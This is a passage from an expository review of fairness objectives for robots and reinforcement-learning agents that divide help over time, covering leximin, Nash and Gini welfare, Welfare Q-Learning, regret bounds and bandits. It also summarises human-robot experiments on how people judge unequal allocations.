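Counting what recipients have already received can also reverse a choice between two divisions. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) gives an example in which one recipient has 10 units so far and the other has none. The robot can now give 5 units to each or 10 to the second. With generalized Gini weights of 0.8 for the worse-off recipient and 0.2 for the better-off one, the equal division scores higher if the robot considers only the future, 5 to 2. If it includes the past, the equal division leaves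 totals of 15 and 5, while giving everything to the second recipient leaves 10 each and scores higher, 10 to 7. Fan and colleagues' learning method, Welfare Q-Learning, keeps a running total for this reason.

*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) compares several kinds of record a robot can keep: everyone's full total, only how far each person is ahead of whoever has least, or totals that reset to zero whenever they are equal. A leximin robot needs to know only how far ahead each person is, but a robot that maximizes Nash welfare also needs to know how large the totals are. Suppose it can give 3 units to Ana or 2 to Ben. If they have 2 and 1 units so far, it helps Ben, because 2 × 3 is more than 5 × 1. If they have 102 and 101, it helps Ana, because 105 × 101 is more than 102 × 103. A Nash welfare robot that starts a new record every January would therefore give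 a small gap a lot of weight at first and almost none by December.

### How often to judge the record

A plan can give everyone equal totals by the end and still make some people wait much longer than others. Alamdari and colleagues imagine a program that distributes 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then does the same for country B. Another sends 10,000 a month to each country for all four months. Each country receives 40,000 under either plan, but under the first, people in country B spend two months without vaccines, and some may fall ill.

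The paper defines long-term fairness as fairness in the final totals. Periodic fairness checks the totals at regular intervals, and anytime fairness checks them after every step. Bounded fairness checks them when particular events occur, such as the delivery of each million vaccines. A designer then has to combine the scores from these checks, perhaps by averaging them or taking the worst. But each score measures only how unequal the totals were on that date, not who was ahead, so the scores can't show whether a later advantage made up for an earlier one. Alamdari and colleagues therefore also propose adding up each person's leads and shortfalls over time.

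By this measure, even strict turn-taking is slightly unfair. If Ana goes first, she is one outing ahead after every odd day and level after every even day, so Ben is never ahead. If the order is Ana, Ben, Ben, Ana, each is ahead once every four days, so the leads cancel.

In reinforcement learning, the length of an episode often sets the period over which fairness is judged. Both Fan and colleagues and Siddique and colleagues start the running totals at zero in each episode. If an episode lasts a day and the robot can give only one outing, the geometric mean is 0 whoever it takes, so having taken Ana yesterday gives it no reason to take Ben today. If an episode lasts a week, the robot has a reason to divide the outings four to three. But it might give Ana the fourth outing every week, and after a year she would have had 52 more than Ben. If an episode lasts a year and only the final totals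 count, the robot could take Ana for the first six months and Ben for the rest.

Discounting also affects the record. If each day counts 0.9 times as much as the day before, an outing on day 30 counts about 5% as much as one on day 1, so two residents with the same number of outings could have very different totals.

The right period for judging fairness depends on whether later help can replace what somebody missed. Two dinners tomorrow don't make up for no dinner today, so the robot should judge meals one at a time. A week or two seems reasonable for garden outings. A designer may want shorter periods than the benefits alone require, since residents who have felt neglected may be slow to see the robot as fair again.

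### Whether a newcomer starts level

Alamdari and colleagues assume a fixed group of people, but residents of a care home come and go. Suppose Dan moves in after 100 days, when Ana and Ben have had 50 outings each. If the robot keeps full totals and enters Dan at zero, it gives him the next 50 outings under both leximin and Nash welfare. If it stores only how far each person is ahead of whoever has least, Ana and Ben are both at zero when Dan arrives, so he starts level with them. A programmer who picks the shorter record to save memory therefore also prevents Ana and Ben from going 50 days without an outing.

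Starting Dan level with the other residents seems fair if the outings are a benefit of living in the home, because he had no claim to them before he arrived. Starting him at zero makes more sense if the totals measure something people need to build up. COVAX, the international COVID vaccine program, aimed for participating countries to progress at the same rate, and Alamdari and colleagues note that its allocation algorithm took past deliveries into account. A resident who arrives weak after months in bed may likewise need extra exercise to catch up.

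The same problem arises when somebody goes away. If Ana spends 20 days in the hospital while Ben goes out daily, a robot that counts outings over the whole history gives her the next 20. Ben might accept that if Ana had been ill, but not if she had been on holiday with her family.

A designer could instead compare outings per day of residence. Ana and Ben have each had one every two days. To match that rate, Dan would get about every second outing at first, and his share would gradually fall toward a third.

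## What robots can learn to optimize, and how the objectives perform in simulation

To be fair over time, a robot must consider what each person has already received, and ordinary reinforcement learning isn't designed for that. Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on rewards adding up. Suppose the care robot has ten minutes left. Under the utilitarian objective, it should spend them with Ana whatever happened earlier, because each minute with her adds 3 units to the total. The robot can therefore learn a single number for each situation, which is the most benefit it can still produce from there. The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the number for the next situation. Most learning methods rely on this relation, the Bellman equation.

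The product does not satisfy the relation. Each minute helps only one resident, so a reward equal to the product of that minute's benefits would always be 0. Yet spending one minute with each resident gives benefits of 3, 2 and 1, whose product is 6. The best use of the last ten minutes also depends on how the robot divided the earlier ones. Maximin and the generalized Gini function have the same problems.

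A designer can restore the relation by including everyone's running total in the robot's description of its situation and rewarding each action by how much it raises the welfare of those totals. But the robot then has far more situations to learn about. A robot maximizing the sum only has to track how many minutes are left, which has 67 possible values. Maximizing the product requires tracking how many minutes each resident has had, which gives 52,394 possibilities for three residents and more than 950 billion for ten.

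### Welfare Q-Learning

In 2022, Fan and colleagues proposed a method that avoids much of this growth. Welfare Q-Learning adapts Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table that estimates, for each action in each situation, how much reward is still to come. Fan and colleagues make each entry a list, with one estimate for each recipient, and the robot also keeps a running total for each recipient. Leaving out discounting, it repeats these steps:

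1. For each possible action, add the estimates in the table to the running totals. Choose the action that gives the highest welfare, or occasionally a random one, to learn about actions it seldom tries.
2. Act, and receive a list of rewards.
3. In the new situation, find the action whose estimates have the highest welfare on their own, without the running totals.
4. Add those estimates to the rewards just received, and move the table's entry for the action just taken part of the way toward the result.
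5. Add the rewards to the running totals.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cora have 30, 20 and 5 units so far. The table predicts further benefits of 12, 4 and 2 if the robot goes to Ana next, and 3, 4 and 6 if it goes to Cora. Going to Ana would lead to totals of 42, 24 and 7, with a product of 7,056. Going to Cora would lead to 33, 24 and 11, with a product of 8,712, so the robot goes to Cora. If it multiplied only the future benefits, it would go to Ana, because 12 × 4 × 2 = 96 is more than 3 × 4 × 6 = 72.

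The robot considers only the future when it updates the table. This keeps the table small, since the robot doesn't need a separate estimate for every combination of totals. But the estimates are then based on the robot ignoring the past from the next step on, so they may understate what it can achieve. Fan and colleagues treat them as lower bounds and don't guarantee that the resulting policy is the best.

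The proof that the table of estimates converges with practice has a gap. It requires that small changes in the estimates have only small effects on the update. But if two actions have estimated benefits of (4, 1) and (1, 4), both products equal 4, so a tiny change can switch the choice and shift both numbers by 3. The method did converge in the experiments, although more slowly when there were more recipients.

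### Taxi routes and treasure

Fan and colleagues tested the method in two simulated worlds with no human recipients, as is usual in this field. The program had to divide benefits fairly among taxi routes in one and kinds of treasure in the other. Later studies use animal species, crops, machines and simulated users as the recipients. In each case a programmer decides what counts as a benefit, and researchers often score a program by the same objective it learned to maximize. A high score for Nash welfare therefore shows that a program can learn to pursue it, but not that people would find the result fair.

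In the first world, a taxi carries one passenger at a time between several pairs of places, and each completed trip earns 30 units for that route. Fan and colleagues compared Welfare Q-Learning with three alternatives. The first maximized a weighted sum, using weights found by searching for the highest Nash welfare. The second served one route at a time and switched at regular intervals. The third used the table from Welfare Q-Learning but ignored the running totals when choosing actions. Episodes lasted 10,000 steps, and results were averaged over 50 runs.

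Welfare Q-Learning had the highest Nash welfare and the second-highest sum. The weighted sum had the highest sum but the lowest Nash welfare, because no set of weights made the taxi serve every route. Switching routes at intervals did almost as well as Welfare Q-Learning on Nash welfare, but only after a search for the best interval, which was 227 steps. Ignoring the running totals lowered both scores. A taxi without a memory has to drive one long loop through all the routes to be fair, while a taxi with running totals can repeat a trip several times before moving on.

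In the second world, gold, gems and swords appear at random on a grid of 25 squares and sometimes vanish before the program reaches them. Welfare Q-Learning again had the highest Nash welfare. The program that switched targets at intervals passed by nearby treasure that wasn't its current target, and the one using the weighted sum left most swords uncollected. When Fan and colleagues raised the reward for a sword from 10 to 50, the weighted-sum program started collecting swords and left the gems instead. Under Nash welfare, which is scale invariant, the mix of treasure collected stayed about the same.

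### Why expected Nash welfare is hard to maximize

No fast method is likely to guarantee nearly optimal expected Nash welfare in every case. Suppose a robot comes to a row of items one at a time and decides who gets each. Its policy is then a way of allocating whole items, so a method that always found a nearly optimal policy would also find a nearly optimal allocation. Euiwoong Lee showed in 2017 that no fast algorithm can do this for Nash welfare beyond a certain degree of accuracy unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Fan and colleagues use this argument to prove that expected Nash welfare is hard to approximate closely. The difficulty doesn't come from uncertainty, because nothing in the example depends on chance.

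The Nash welfare of expected returns is much easier to maximize. The robot may then choose at random, and giving Ana a radio with a probability of 40% counts the same as giving her 40% of the radio, so every item is in effect divisible. Mandal and Gan describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. Each person's expected return is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the sum of the logarithms of the expected returns has no false peaks where a search could get stuck. If the robot already knows how its surroundings behave, a computer can find the best policy efficiently. However, such a policy may leave somebody with nothing on any particular day.

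Hardness results describe how quickly the work can grow with the size of the problem, so they don't rule out exact solutions for small groups. With three residents and 66 minutes, a computer can easily check all 52,394 combinations of minutes.

### Learning for three people and for thirty

A robot that doesn't know how its surroundings behave has to make mistakes while it learns. Mandal and Gan measure the effect of these mistakes by regret, the gap between the best policy's score and the robot's score in each episode, added up over all episodes. In the table, *n* is the number of people, *H* the number of steps in an episode, *S* the number of situations, *A* the number of actions and *T* the number of episodes. Each person receives between 0 and 1 units at each step. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms.

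| Objective | Mandal and Gan's algorithm has regret of at most | In the worst case, any algorithm has regret of at least |
|---|---|---|
| Nash welfare | *nH*^(*n*+1) × *S*√(*AT*) | *n*(*H*/2)^*n* × √(*SAT*) |
| Maximin or generalized Gini | *H*² × *S*√(*AT*) | √(*HSAT*) |

Every formula grows with the square root of *T*, so the average gap per episode shrinks as *T* increases. Only the formulas for Nash welfare depend on the number of people, and they grow exponentially with that number. With 66 steps, *n*(*H*/2)^*n* is about 108,000 for three people and about 10⁴⁷ for thirty.

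These numbers look worse than they are, because the product grows exponentially with the number of people. In the example behind the lower limit, everybody benefits from the same situation, so the robot has no conflict to resolve. If we measure the shortfall as a percentage of the geometric mean, it is about the same for thirty people as for three.

The upper limit is a more serious problem when people have to share the robot's time. Suppose each person gains 1 unit for every step the robot spends with them, and the best policy divides the steps equally. Guaranteeing the same percentage shortfall for thirty people as for three would take 100 times as many episodes under maximin, but about 10⁸⁸ times as many under Nash welfare. The guarantee for Nash welfare may still be useful for three people, but it is useless for thirty. A robot might learn Nash welfare much faster than this, but the theorem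 doesn't guarantee it.

The generalized Gini function has a different problem with large groups. At the start of each episode, Mandal and Gan's algorithm plans using optimistic assumptions about whatever it hasn't yet learned. For the Gini function, the plan must account for every possible order of the recipients from worst-off to best-off. There are 6 possible orders for three people and about 2.7 × 10³² for thirty.

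For maximin, Mandal and Gan also give an algorithm that uses ordinary reinforcement learning on a weighted sum. Before each episode, a second program adjusts the weights with the goal of minimizing the robot's score, so whoever is behind tends to get more weight. In the care home, the weights would hover around 2/11 for Ana, 3/11 for Ben and 6/11 for Cora, where every division of the 66 minutes gets the same score, and small shifts in the weights would send the robot to each resident in turn. The totals over all episodes are fair, but the division within a single episode may not be.

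### Deep learning with Gini weights

When there are too many situations to list in a table, a program can use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network produces the estimates. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adapted widely used algorithms of this kind to maximize a generalized Gini function. The designer has to fix the function's weights before training, so a care home that later wanted to give the worst-off resident more priority would have to retrain its robot.

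*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Siddique and colleagues, avoids this by training one network on many randomly drawn sets of weights, which it receives as input along with the situation. After training, staff could try several sets and keep the one whose results they prefer. The researchers built one version without memory, one that also receives the running totals, and one that receives the totals and chooses partly at random.

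All three were tested in simulations of treasure hunting, wildlife management, and seven products competing for advertising. In the wildlife simulation, a program protects two endangered species, sea otters and the abalones they eat, and the benefit to each species is its population density. Over five runs, the new programs had higher Gini scores than three established methods for learning sets of policies. With the two species, the running totals improved the score, and random choice improved it further.

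This didn't reduce the variety of policies. Hypervolume measures how wide a range of good trade-offs a set of policies covers. In the treasure hunt, the version with running totals and random choice reached 2.44 million, compared with 1.75 million for the best established method. The gap was small for the two species, at 29,100 to 28,200, and the advertising results were too close to separate. But hypervolume doesn't measure fairness, because a set of policies can cover a wide range of trade-offs even if few of the policies treat people equally.

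### Adjusting a finished policy

A care home may buy a robot whose policy already maximizes total benefit. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, also by Siddique and colleagues, leaves such a policy unchanged and adjusts the robot's choices while it runs. A second network, QFair, takes the situation and the running totals as input and estimates how much each action would add to the Gini score. The robot multiplies each action's original probability by a factor that rises exponentially with this estimate, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1.

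Suppose the original policy goes to Ana 80% of the time, Ben 15% and Cora 5%, and the adjustments are −1, 0 and +1. The factors are about 0.37, 1 and 2.72, so the new probabilities are about 51%, 26% and 23%. Siddique and colleagues train QFair on records of the original policy running, with some random actions mixed in. The designer can change the weight given to QFair's estimates without retraining either network.

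With the sea otters and abalones, the adjusted policies had the most even populations and the highest minimum, and their totals were competitive. The results were much worse in a simulated farm where a program harvests apples, melons, berries and wheat. In the table, PPO, A2C and DQN are standard learning algorithms, and the figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | Total reward | Worst-off crop | Best-off crop |
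|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on the total | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| The same kind of policy, adjusted by QFair | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| PPO, trained on the Gini function | 483 | 52 | 203 |
| A2C, trained on the Gini function | 614 | 0.00 | 613 |
| DQN, trained on the Gini function | 619 | 0.05 | 559 |

QFair raised the total by 15% and brought the two middle crops about 81 units between them, but the worst-off crop still got almost nothing. Multiplying probabilities may be part of the reason. If the original policy went to Cora only once in 10,000 choices, the adjustment in the example would raise this to about six in 10,000. Training on the Gini function from the start gave the worst-off crop 52 units with PPO but lowered the total by 31%, and it failed with A2C and DQN. So a designer who chooses a fair objective still has to check what the trained robot does for the person who gets least.

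### Nash welfare when users compare options

Learning is simpler when a robot repeatedly chooses among the same options and its choices don't change the situation. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (Ahmed and Ghasemi, 2026) studies a version in which users only say which of two options they prefer, without rating either. For example, a robot might play two pieces of music and ask each person in the room to pick one.

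Ahmed and Ghasemi assume that each user has a favorite option, which the user prefers to each other option more than half the time. An option's score for a user is twice the probability that the user prefers it to that favorite, so the favorite scores 1. The program searches for the lottery over options that maximizes the product of the users' expected scores. The table shows the benefit each user accumulated in simulations with ten users and ten options, averaged over 30 runs.

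| Rule | Average user | Worst-off user |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the product | 110,179 | 70,546 |
| Maximize the sum | 113,473 | 47,101 |
| Pick a user at random and play their favorite | 100,076 | 73,568 |

Optimizing the product instead of the sum lowered the average benefit by only 3% and raised the worst-off user's benefit by 50%. Playing a random user's favorite helped the worst-off user slightly more but lowered the average by another 9%. The figures for the sum come from whichever of two utilitarian programs did better on each measure, so a weak baseline doesn't explain the gap.

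The scores measure how consistently people prefer something, not how strongly. If Ben always picks waltzes over hymns but enjoys hymns almost as much, hymns score 0 for him. The program would treat an hour of hymns as worthless to Ben, and because it maximizes a product, it would never play only hymns, however much everyone else loved them.

Ahmed and Ghasemi also prove that this kind of fairness is slow to learn. The robot has to keep playing Ana's favorite music to find out how much she likes other music by comparison, even though her favorite may be worthless to everybody else. In the worst case, total regret grows at least in proportion to *T*^(2/3), where *T* is now the number of rounds. Cutting the average regret per round to a tenth can therefore take 1,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times when total regret grows with the square root of *T*.

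Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2026), in *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits*, apply the product to people who arrive one after another, such as patients in a trial. They compare the best option's expected benefit with the geometric mean of everyone's expected benefit. A program that learned quickly by giving the first few patients nearly useless treatments would therefore score badly.

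At first, their program makes about half of its choices to gain information and the rest by a lottery whose expected benefit is at least 1/(*d* + 1) of the best option's, where *d* is the number of features that describe each option. Once its estimates are good enough, it switches to a standard algorithm. The guaranteed limit on average loss is proportional to *d*/√*T*, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. An earlier method had *d*^(5/4) in place of *d*. With 16 features, the new limit is half the earlier one, so the program needs about a quarter as many people to guarantee the same loss. The guarantee is weaker for objectives that give more weight to the unluckiest person. With 16 features, the limit for the power mean with *p* = −1 is four times the limit for Nash welfare.

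### When recipients are interchangeable

Large groups are much easier to serve fairly if everyone benefits in the same way. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) studies many separate processes that share a limited resource, such as machines that need the same repair crew. If the processes are interchangeable, a program can maximize their average return and still be fair, as long as its policy doesn't depend on which process is which.

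The proof takes any policy and randomly shuffles the participants' names before the policy starts. The total stays the same, but everybody's expected return is now the average. Any anonymous, concave welfare function rates this equal result at least as highly as the original. The best policy for the average, with the names shuffled, is therefore also the best under maximin, Nash welfare or a generalized Gini function. The theorem covers fairness only in expected returns, so some participants may still end up doing much worse than others. It also doesn't apply to Ana, Ben and Cora, because they benefit at different rates.

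A program that ignores identities only needs to count how many participants are in each condition. If each of thirty machines can be in one of three conditions, there are about 206 trillion ways to assign conditions to machines, but only 496 possible combinations of counts.

Tu and colleagues tested this with up to five machines, using Gini weights that halve from each rank to the next. With five machines and one of two sets of costs, the best possible score was 13.77. Their program reached 12.96 when trained only on groups of five, and 13.28 when trained on groups of different sizes. Replacing each machine in strict rotation scored 11.87. Always replacing the most worn machine scored 10.01, although the Gini function gives the worst-off machine the most weight. Always helping whoever is currently worst off may therefore be a poor way to improve the worst long-run outcome.

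### Teams without a central controller

Several robots can serve more people than one robot can, but each added robot multiplies the number of possible joint actions. If each robot has ten possible actions, a central controller must choose among 1,000 combinations for three robots and 10 billion for ten. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let each robot learn its own policy.

Jiang and Lu (2019) proposed FEN, in which programs pass information to one another instead of reporting to a center. Zimmer and colleagues (2021) extended Gini-fair learning to cooperating programs without a central controller. FEN aims at fairness among the programs themselves. This is also fairness among residents if each resident has their own robot and the robots compete for, say, the only elevator. But if every robot serves everyone, all the robots could do equally well while Cora got nothing.

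Chouaki and colleagues designed their method for robots that serve everyone. In their simulated delivery task, three robots supply three types of household. Each robot learns separately and treats the others as part of its surroundings. After every episode, it becomes more likely to repeat its actions if the team's final totals had high Nash welfare, and less likely if they had low Nash welfare. Each robot chooses actions based on what it has observed and a running record of deliveries.

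The robots matched the fairness of a single program that controlled all three. They also did better than a team in which each robot served only one type of household. Chouaki and colleagues tested two versions, one in which each robot had a record of the whole team's deliveries and one in which it had a record of only its own. The second version was just as fair and more efficient, and it is more practical because robots at work may not have a record of what the others have delivered. But it requires a way to divide the team's results among the robots. A robot that has only its own record also can't detect that another robot has broken down and left a household with nothing.

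## How people react to the way a robot divides its help

People can resent the way a robot treats them, which the taxi and crop simulations don't capture. Their reactions may affect how well they work, how they get on with one another and whether they keep using the robot. Most experiments put two people and a machine in a game or a simple building task. They vary how the machine divides turns or attention but seldom measure how much each person benefits, so they provide only indirect evidence about which objective to choose.

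### Unequal turns in a team

In *Robot Assisted Tower Construction* (Jung, DiFranzo and colleagues, 2018), 62 pairs of people were asked to build the tallest tower they could from 20 wooden blocks. A robot arm handed out the blocks one at a time, and only the person who received a block could place it. In 32 pairs each person got 10 blocks, and in the other 30 one person got 13 and the other 7. An experimenter secretly controlled the arm, but the participants believed the robot was choosing whoever could best help the team at that moment.

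Pairs with unequal shares were less satisfied with their relationship, rating it 5.65 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.16 for the others (p = 0.006). Tower heights did not differ significantly. In one pair, a woman held out her hand for the next block, but the robot put it in front of her partner. She drew back her hand with a tense expression, and the two exchanged awkward smiles. Participants also invented reasons for the robot's choices. One thought the robot had noticed how gently they placed their blocks.

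Money may explain part of the result. Every pair earned an $8 bonus, and before anyone filled in the questionnaire, the experimenters split it $4 and $4 if the blocks had been divided equally, or $6 and $2 if they hadn't. Jung and colleagues also averaged the two partners' ratings, so we can't tell whether the person with 7 blocks minded more. If the division of blocks did cause the difference, unequal division does some harm that a robot would miss if it measured only the tower's height. A utilitarian would have to subtract that harm from the total, and might then prefer equal division whenever it reduces output only a little.

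### A robot that guarantees turns while it learns

A minimum-rate constraint guarantees everyone a minimum share of the turns, and at its highest possible setting everyone gets equal turns. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* tested three settings with an algorithm that has to learn who is best at a task while giving everyone that minimum.

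The algorithm builds on a standard method called Upper Confidence Bound, which scores each person by their average result so far plus a bonus that shrinks as they have more turns. The robot picks the person with the highest score. The bonus makes the robot try people who have had few turns, but in the long run someone who performs poorly gets hardly any.

To guarantee each person a minimum share of turns, the new algorithm divides time into short blocks and reserves one turn in each block for every person. With two players and a minimum share of a quarter, each block has four turns. The first turn might belong to one player and the third to the other, while the standard method decides the second and fourth. Nobody is ever more than one turn short of the guarantee. Another version has no reserved turns. With the same two players, it follows the standard method half the time and otherwise picks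 a player at random. This secures the minimum share only on average, so a player can still get less than that for a long stretch.

Suppose the care robot works in one-minute turns and guarantees each resident a sixth of them. In every block of six, it reserves one turn each for Ana, Ben and Cora and gives the other three to whoever seems to benefit most. Once it has learned that Ana benefits most, the division approaches the 44, 11 and 11 minutes found earlier for this floor. The paper proves that the robot loses little while learning, compared with the best policy that reserves the same turns. This loss doesn't include the benefit given up by the guarantee itself.

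282 people played Tetris online in pairs, with one score for the team. Each game had 30 turns of seven pieces, and after each turn the algorithm decided who would play next. Each player was guaranteed at least 25%, 33% or 50% of the turns, and at 50% the players alternated. The researchers then compared the weaker players, those who had done worse than their partner by the end.

Weaker players trusted the 33% system more than the 25% one (p = 0.037). They also seemed to trust the 50% system more than the 25% one, but that difference was not quite significant (p = 0.061). These pairwise tests are more reliable than the paper's overall p-value, which does not match the F statistic printed beside it. Players' fairness ratings did not differ significantly among the three systems. Under the 25% system, however, weaker players rated the fairness of their own share 4.0 out of 7, while stronger players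 rated theirs 4.8. One player wrote that giving the more competent person more turns "makes sense but was why it felt unfair".

The guarantee did not significantly change the team's score, and the median score rose with the minimum share. Weaker players seemed to score less per turn when they had fewer turns, perhaps because they stopped trying. If so, people's rates of benefit are not fixed, unlike in the care home example. A robot that gave Cora few minutes could discourage her, record that she now gained even less from each minute, and cut her time again. Even a utilitarian designer would then have a reason to guarantee her some time. The experiment supports a minimum share of about a third for two people, but gives little reason to prefer a half to a third.

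### What people with the smaller share think

A later Tetris experiment, reported in *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior* (Claure, Kim and colleagues, 2023), used much more unequal shares. Its 232 participants played in pairs, and each received about 10%, 50% or 90% of the blocks. Chance, not skill, decided who got more. The experiment presented the allocator as an AI system in half of the conditions and as a person in the other half, although it was always an algorithm.

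| Share of blocks | Fairness of the division (out of 5) | Fairness of the process (out of 5) | Closeness to partner (out of 7) | Closeness to allocator (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.81 | 2.80 | 2.73 | 2.56 |
| 50% | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.57 | 3.20 |
| 90% | 3.84 | 3.47 | 3.47 | 3.73 |

People with 10% of the blocks thought the division less fair than the others did, and they felt more distant from both the allocator and their partner, even though the partner had no say. People with 90% thought their share about as fair as people with half thought theirs. The average rating across both partners in an unequal pair was about 3.3, only a third of a point below the rating for equal shares, but the partner with few blocks rated the division almost a full point lower. A designer who looked only at average satisfaction would miss most of this drop, which is a practical reason to examine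 the worst-off recipient separately, whatever the robot maximizes.

Participants judged fairness about the same whether they believed a person or an AI system was allocating the turns. Claure and colleagues report that the type of allocator changed how dominant the favored players thought their partners were, but their abstract and results section give opposite directions for this effect. Pairs with unequal turns had an average team score of 896 points, compared with 548 for pairs with equal turns. They report the difference as significant, but the estimated effect is 194 points with a standard error of 175, so chance could easily have produced it. Neither Tetris experiment gives utilitarians good evidence that concentrating turns on one player raises the total score.

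People who lose by an unequal division may not accept it, even when it is efficient. Büttner, Sourkounis and colleagues (2023), in *Excuse Me, Something Is Unfair!*, had a service robot distribute resources among competing team members. People could regard a technically efficient strategy as unfair, especially when it disadvantaged them, and they then thought worse of the robot. A follow-up experiment with 44 people, *Something Is Unfair. Can You Explain Why?* (Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues, 2026), tested whether spoken explanations from the robot helped. The explanations drew attention to the cause of the unfairness but did not offset the disadvantaged people's poorer opinion of the robot. A utilitarian care robot could truthfully tell Ben and Cora that Ana benefits most from its time, but its designers shouldn't expect this to satisfy them.

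### What observers and participants count as fair

In *Unfair! Perceptions of Fairness in Human-Robot Teams* (Chang, Trafton and colleagues, 2021), 95 people with nothing to gain or lose watched a one-minute animation online of two workers and a robot preparing a restaurant. Chris was best at moving boxes, Pat was best at cutting flowers, and the robot was equally good at everything. All three completed six tasks. In some versions the robot spent equal time working alongside each person, and in others it worked only alongside Chris. The versions also differed in whether Chris and Pat could do equal amounts of the work they were best at.

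Viewers noticed both differences. On a seven-point scale, they rated the robot's use of time 5.6 when it divided its time equally and 4.2 when it helped only Chris. For letting people use their strengths, they gave it 5.6 when the opportunities were equal and 4.1 when they weren't. But each kind of unfairness also lowered the rating for the other. When the question was only about strengths, for example, the robot scored 5.6 if it had divided its time equally and 4.1 if it hadn't. A questionnaire about one kind of fairness may therefore also measure another.

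The preference for equal time counts against a robot that spends the whole afternoon with Ana. It doesn't help a designer choose between Nash welfare and leximin, because neither worker in the animation needed extra time to benefit as much as the other.

A formula that matches observers' judgments may also fail with the people it affects. *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (Chang, Baraka and colleagues, 2025) extended the measure of strengths and tested it on participants. In a virtual bakery, a robot assigned two types of cookie, one easy to decorate and one hard, to a participant and a teammate. An efficient algorithm assigned the cookies to make the most of the team's skills. A fair algorithm tried to equalize both how much each person's skills contributed and how far each person got the cookies they liked.

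The formula predicted a rating of 7 out of 7 for the fair algorithm. Six participants gave it 3.3 on average, not much more than the 2.7 they gave the efficient one. They rated the efficient algorithm slightly higher on the use of strengths. Their teams decorated about 19 cookies under the fair algorithm, compared with 25 under the efficient one. Equalizing contributions takes suitable work away from the most capable person, and the most capable participants wanted more of that work.

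Chang and colleagues then tried a measure based on equity. It divides how much a person likes their assigned tasks by that person's skill, and treats the division as fair when the result is the same for both people. The new algorithm gave this measure a weight of 30% and efficiency 70%. Seven participants rated the new algorithm 5.0 for overall fairness and the efficient algorithm 4.9. Four said which robot they would rather work with again, and they split evenly. The sample is too small for these results to be more than hints. All seven participants were also more capable than their teammate, which was actually a program, so the study has no ratings from a less capable person.

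Equity depends on what people contribute, whereas the main objectives (the sum, the product and leximin) depend only on how much people benefit. If a designer thought that Ana had earned extra time by helping to lead the exercises, the robot would have to give her utility more weight, which violates anonymity. Such weighting may be reasonable in a factory or a bakery, but it would be hard to defend in a care home, where the residents who can contribute least may need the most help.

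### How judgments change during a session

In all these studies, people gave ratings after the robot had finished or after a whole session with it. *The Dynamics of Human Fairness Judgments towards a Robot* (Claure, Narcomey and colleagues, 2026) measured judgments at several points. In the first experiment, 40 people played a shooting game against a robot called Shutter while another robot, Nao, helped both sides. Players earned a dollar for each two-minute round they won. After every round, they watched a recording and rated how fair Nao's support toward them had been up to the 5-, 60- and 119-second marks.

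In one round, Nao helped both sides equally throughout, and the ratings stayed stable, averaging 3.35 out of 5. In the other two rounds, it favored one side for half of the round.

| When Nao favored one side | Rating at 5 seconds | At 60 seconds | At 119 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minute | 2.88 | 1.92 | 2.22 |
| Second minute | 2.82 | 3.25 | 1.82 |

Ratings fell sharply once Nao started to favor someone. When it went back to helping people equally, ratings rose a little, but the rise was not statistically significant. Claure and colleagues conclude that perceived fairness is slow to recover.

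A simpler explanation may be that the players were keeping count. Nao went back to helping both sides equally but never made up for the first minute, so the total help was still unequal when the round ended, and the players were judging the whole round up to that point. To find out, researchers would need a robot that gives the neglected player extra help afterward. This matters for the choice of objective because a robot that applies Nash welfare or leximin to running totals would compensate the neglected player, while a robot that resets the totals every minute would not.

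Whether Nao favored the participant or Shutter made no significant difference to the ratings (p = 0.10). This is surprising because *When it is ok to give the Robot Less* (2023) found that children consider inequality less unfair when it affects a robot. Adults who feel the same way should have been more lenient when Nao favored them over Shutter. But with only 40 participants split between the two conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

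The second experiment replaced the competition with separate goals. In 36 pairs, each person could earn $2 by reaching a target score, whatever the other person did. Shutter announced its policy, then helped them for three minutes. Under "support equally", it switched sides every 15 seconds. Under "support weaker", it helped whoever was at least 50 points behind. In the biased versions, it spent 50 seconds of every minute helping the same person.

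Players rated the biased policies 2.9 out of 5 on average and the unbiased ones 3.7. By the end, the rating for biased help had dropped to 2.4. Players had just learned who had earned the money, so they may have been judging the help partly by its results, but another minute of biased help could also explain the drop. The final rating also depended on what players had expected. Those who expected an unbiased robot gave it 2.1 if it was biased and 3.9 if it was not. Those who expected bias gave 2.7 and 3.4, but this difference was not significant.

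Comparing the two unbiased policies would help a designer choose an objective. "Support equally" divides time as Nash welfare does when every minute helps as much as the last, and "support weaker" resembles maximin applied to the players' scores. But the main analysis pools the two policies, so it can't show which one people considered fairer. Analyzing the policies separately would still be a poor test of leximin. When the scores were within 50 points of each other, the "support weaker" robot did nothing, whereas a leximin robot would have kept working because it could still help both players.

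### A model of suspicion

Ahmad and Fukuchi (2026), in *Towards a Cognitive Model for Inferring Dynamic Fairness Perception*, offer an explanation of the slow recovery that doesn't depend on keeping count. In their model, a person watches whom the robot helps and infers how much the robot cares about each recipient. The person starts out unsure and updates this belief by Bayes' rule after every action. Perceived fairness is then:

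fairness = (1 − *c*) × 0.5 + *c* × *g*

Here *c* is the person's confidence in the inference, from 0 to 1, and *g* is 1 if the robot seems to care equally about both recipients and falls to 0 if it seems to care about only one. A person with no evidence rates fairness at a neutral 0.5. With a confidence of 0.8, fairness is 0.9 if the robot seems to care equally about both and 0.1 if it seems to care about only one.

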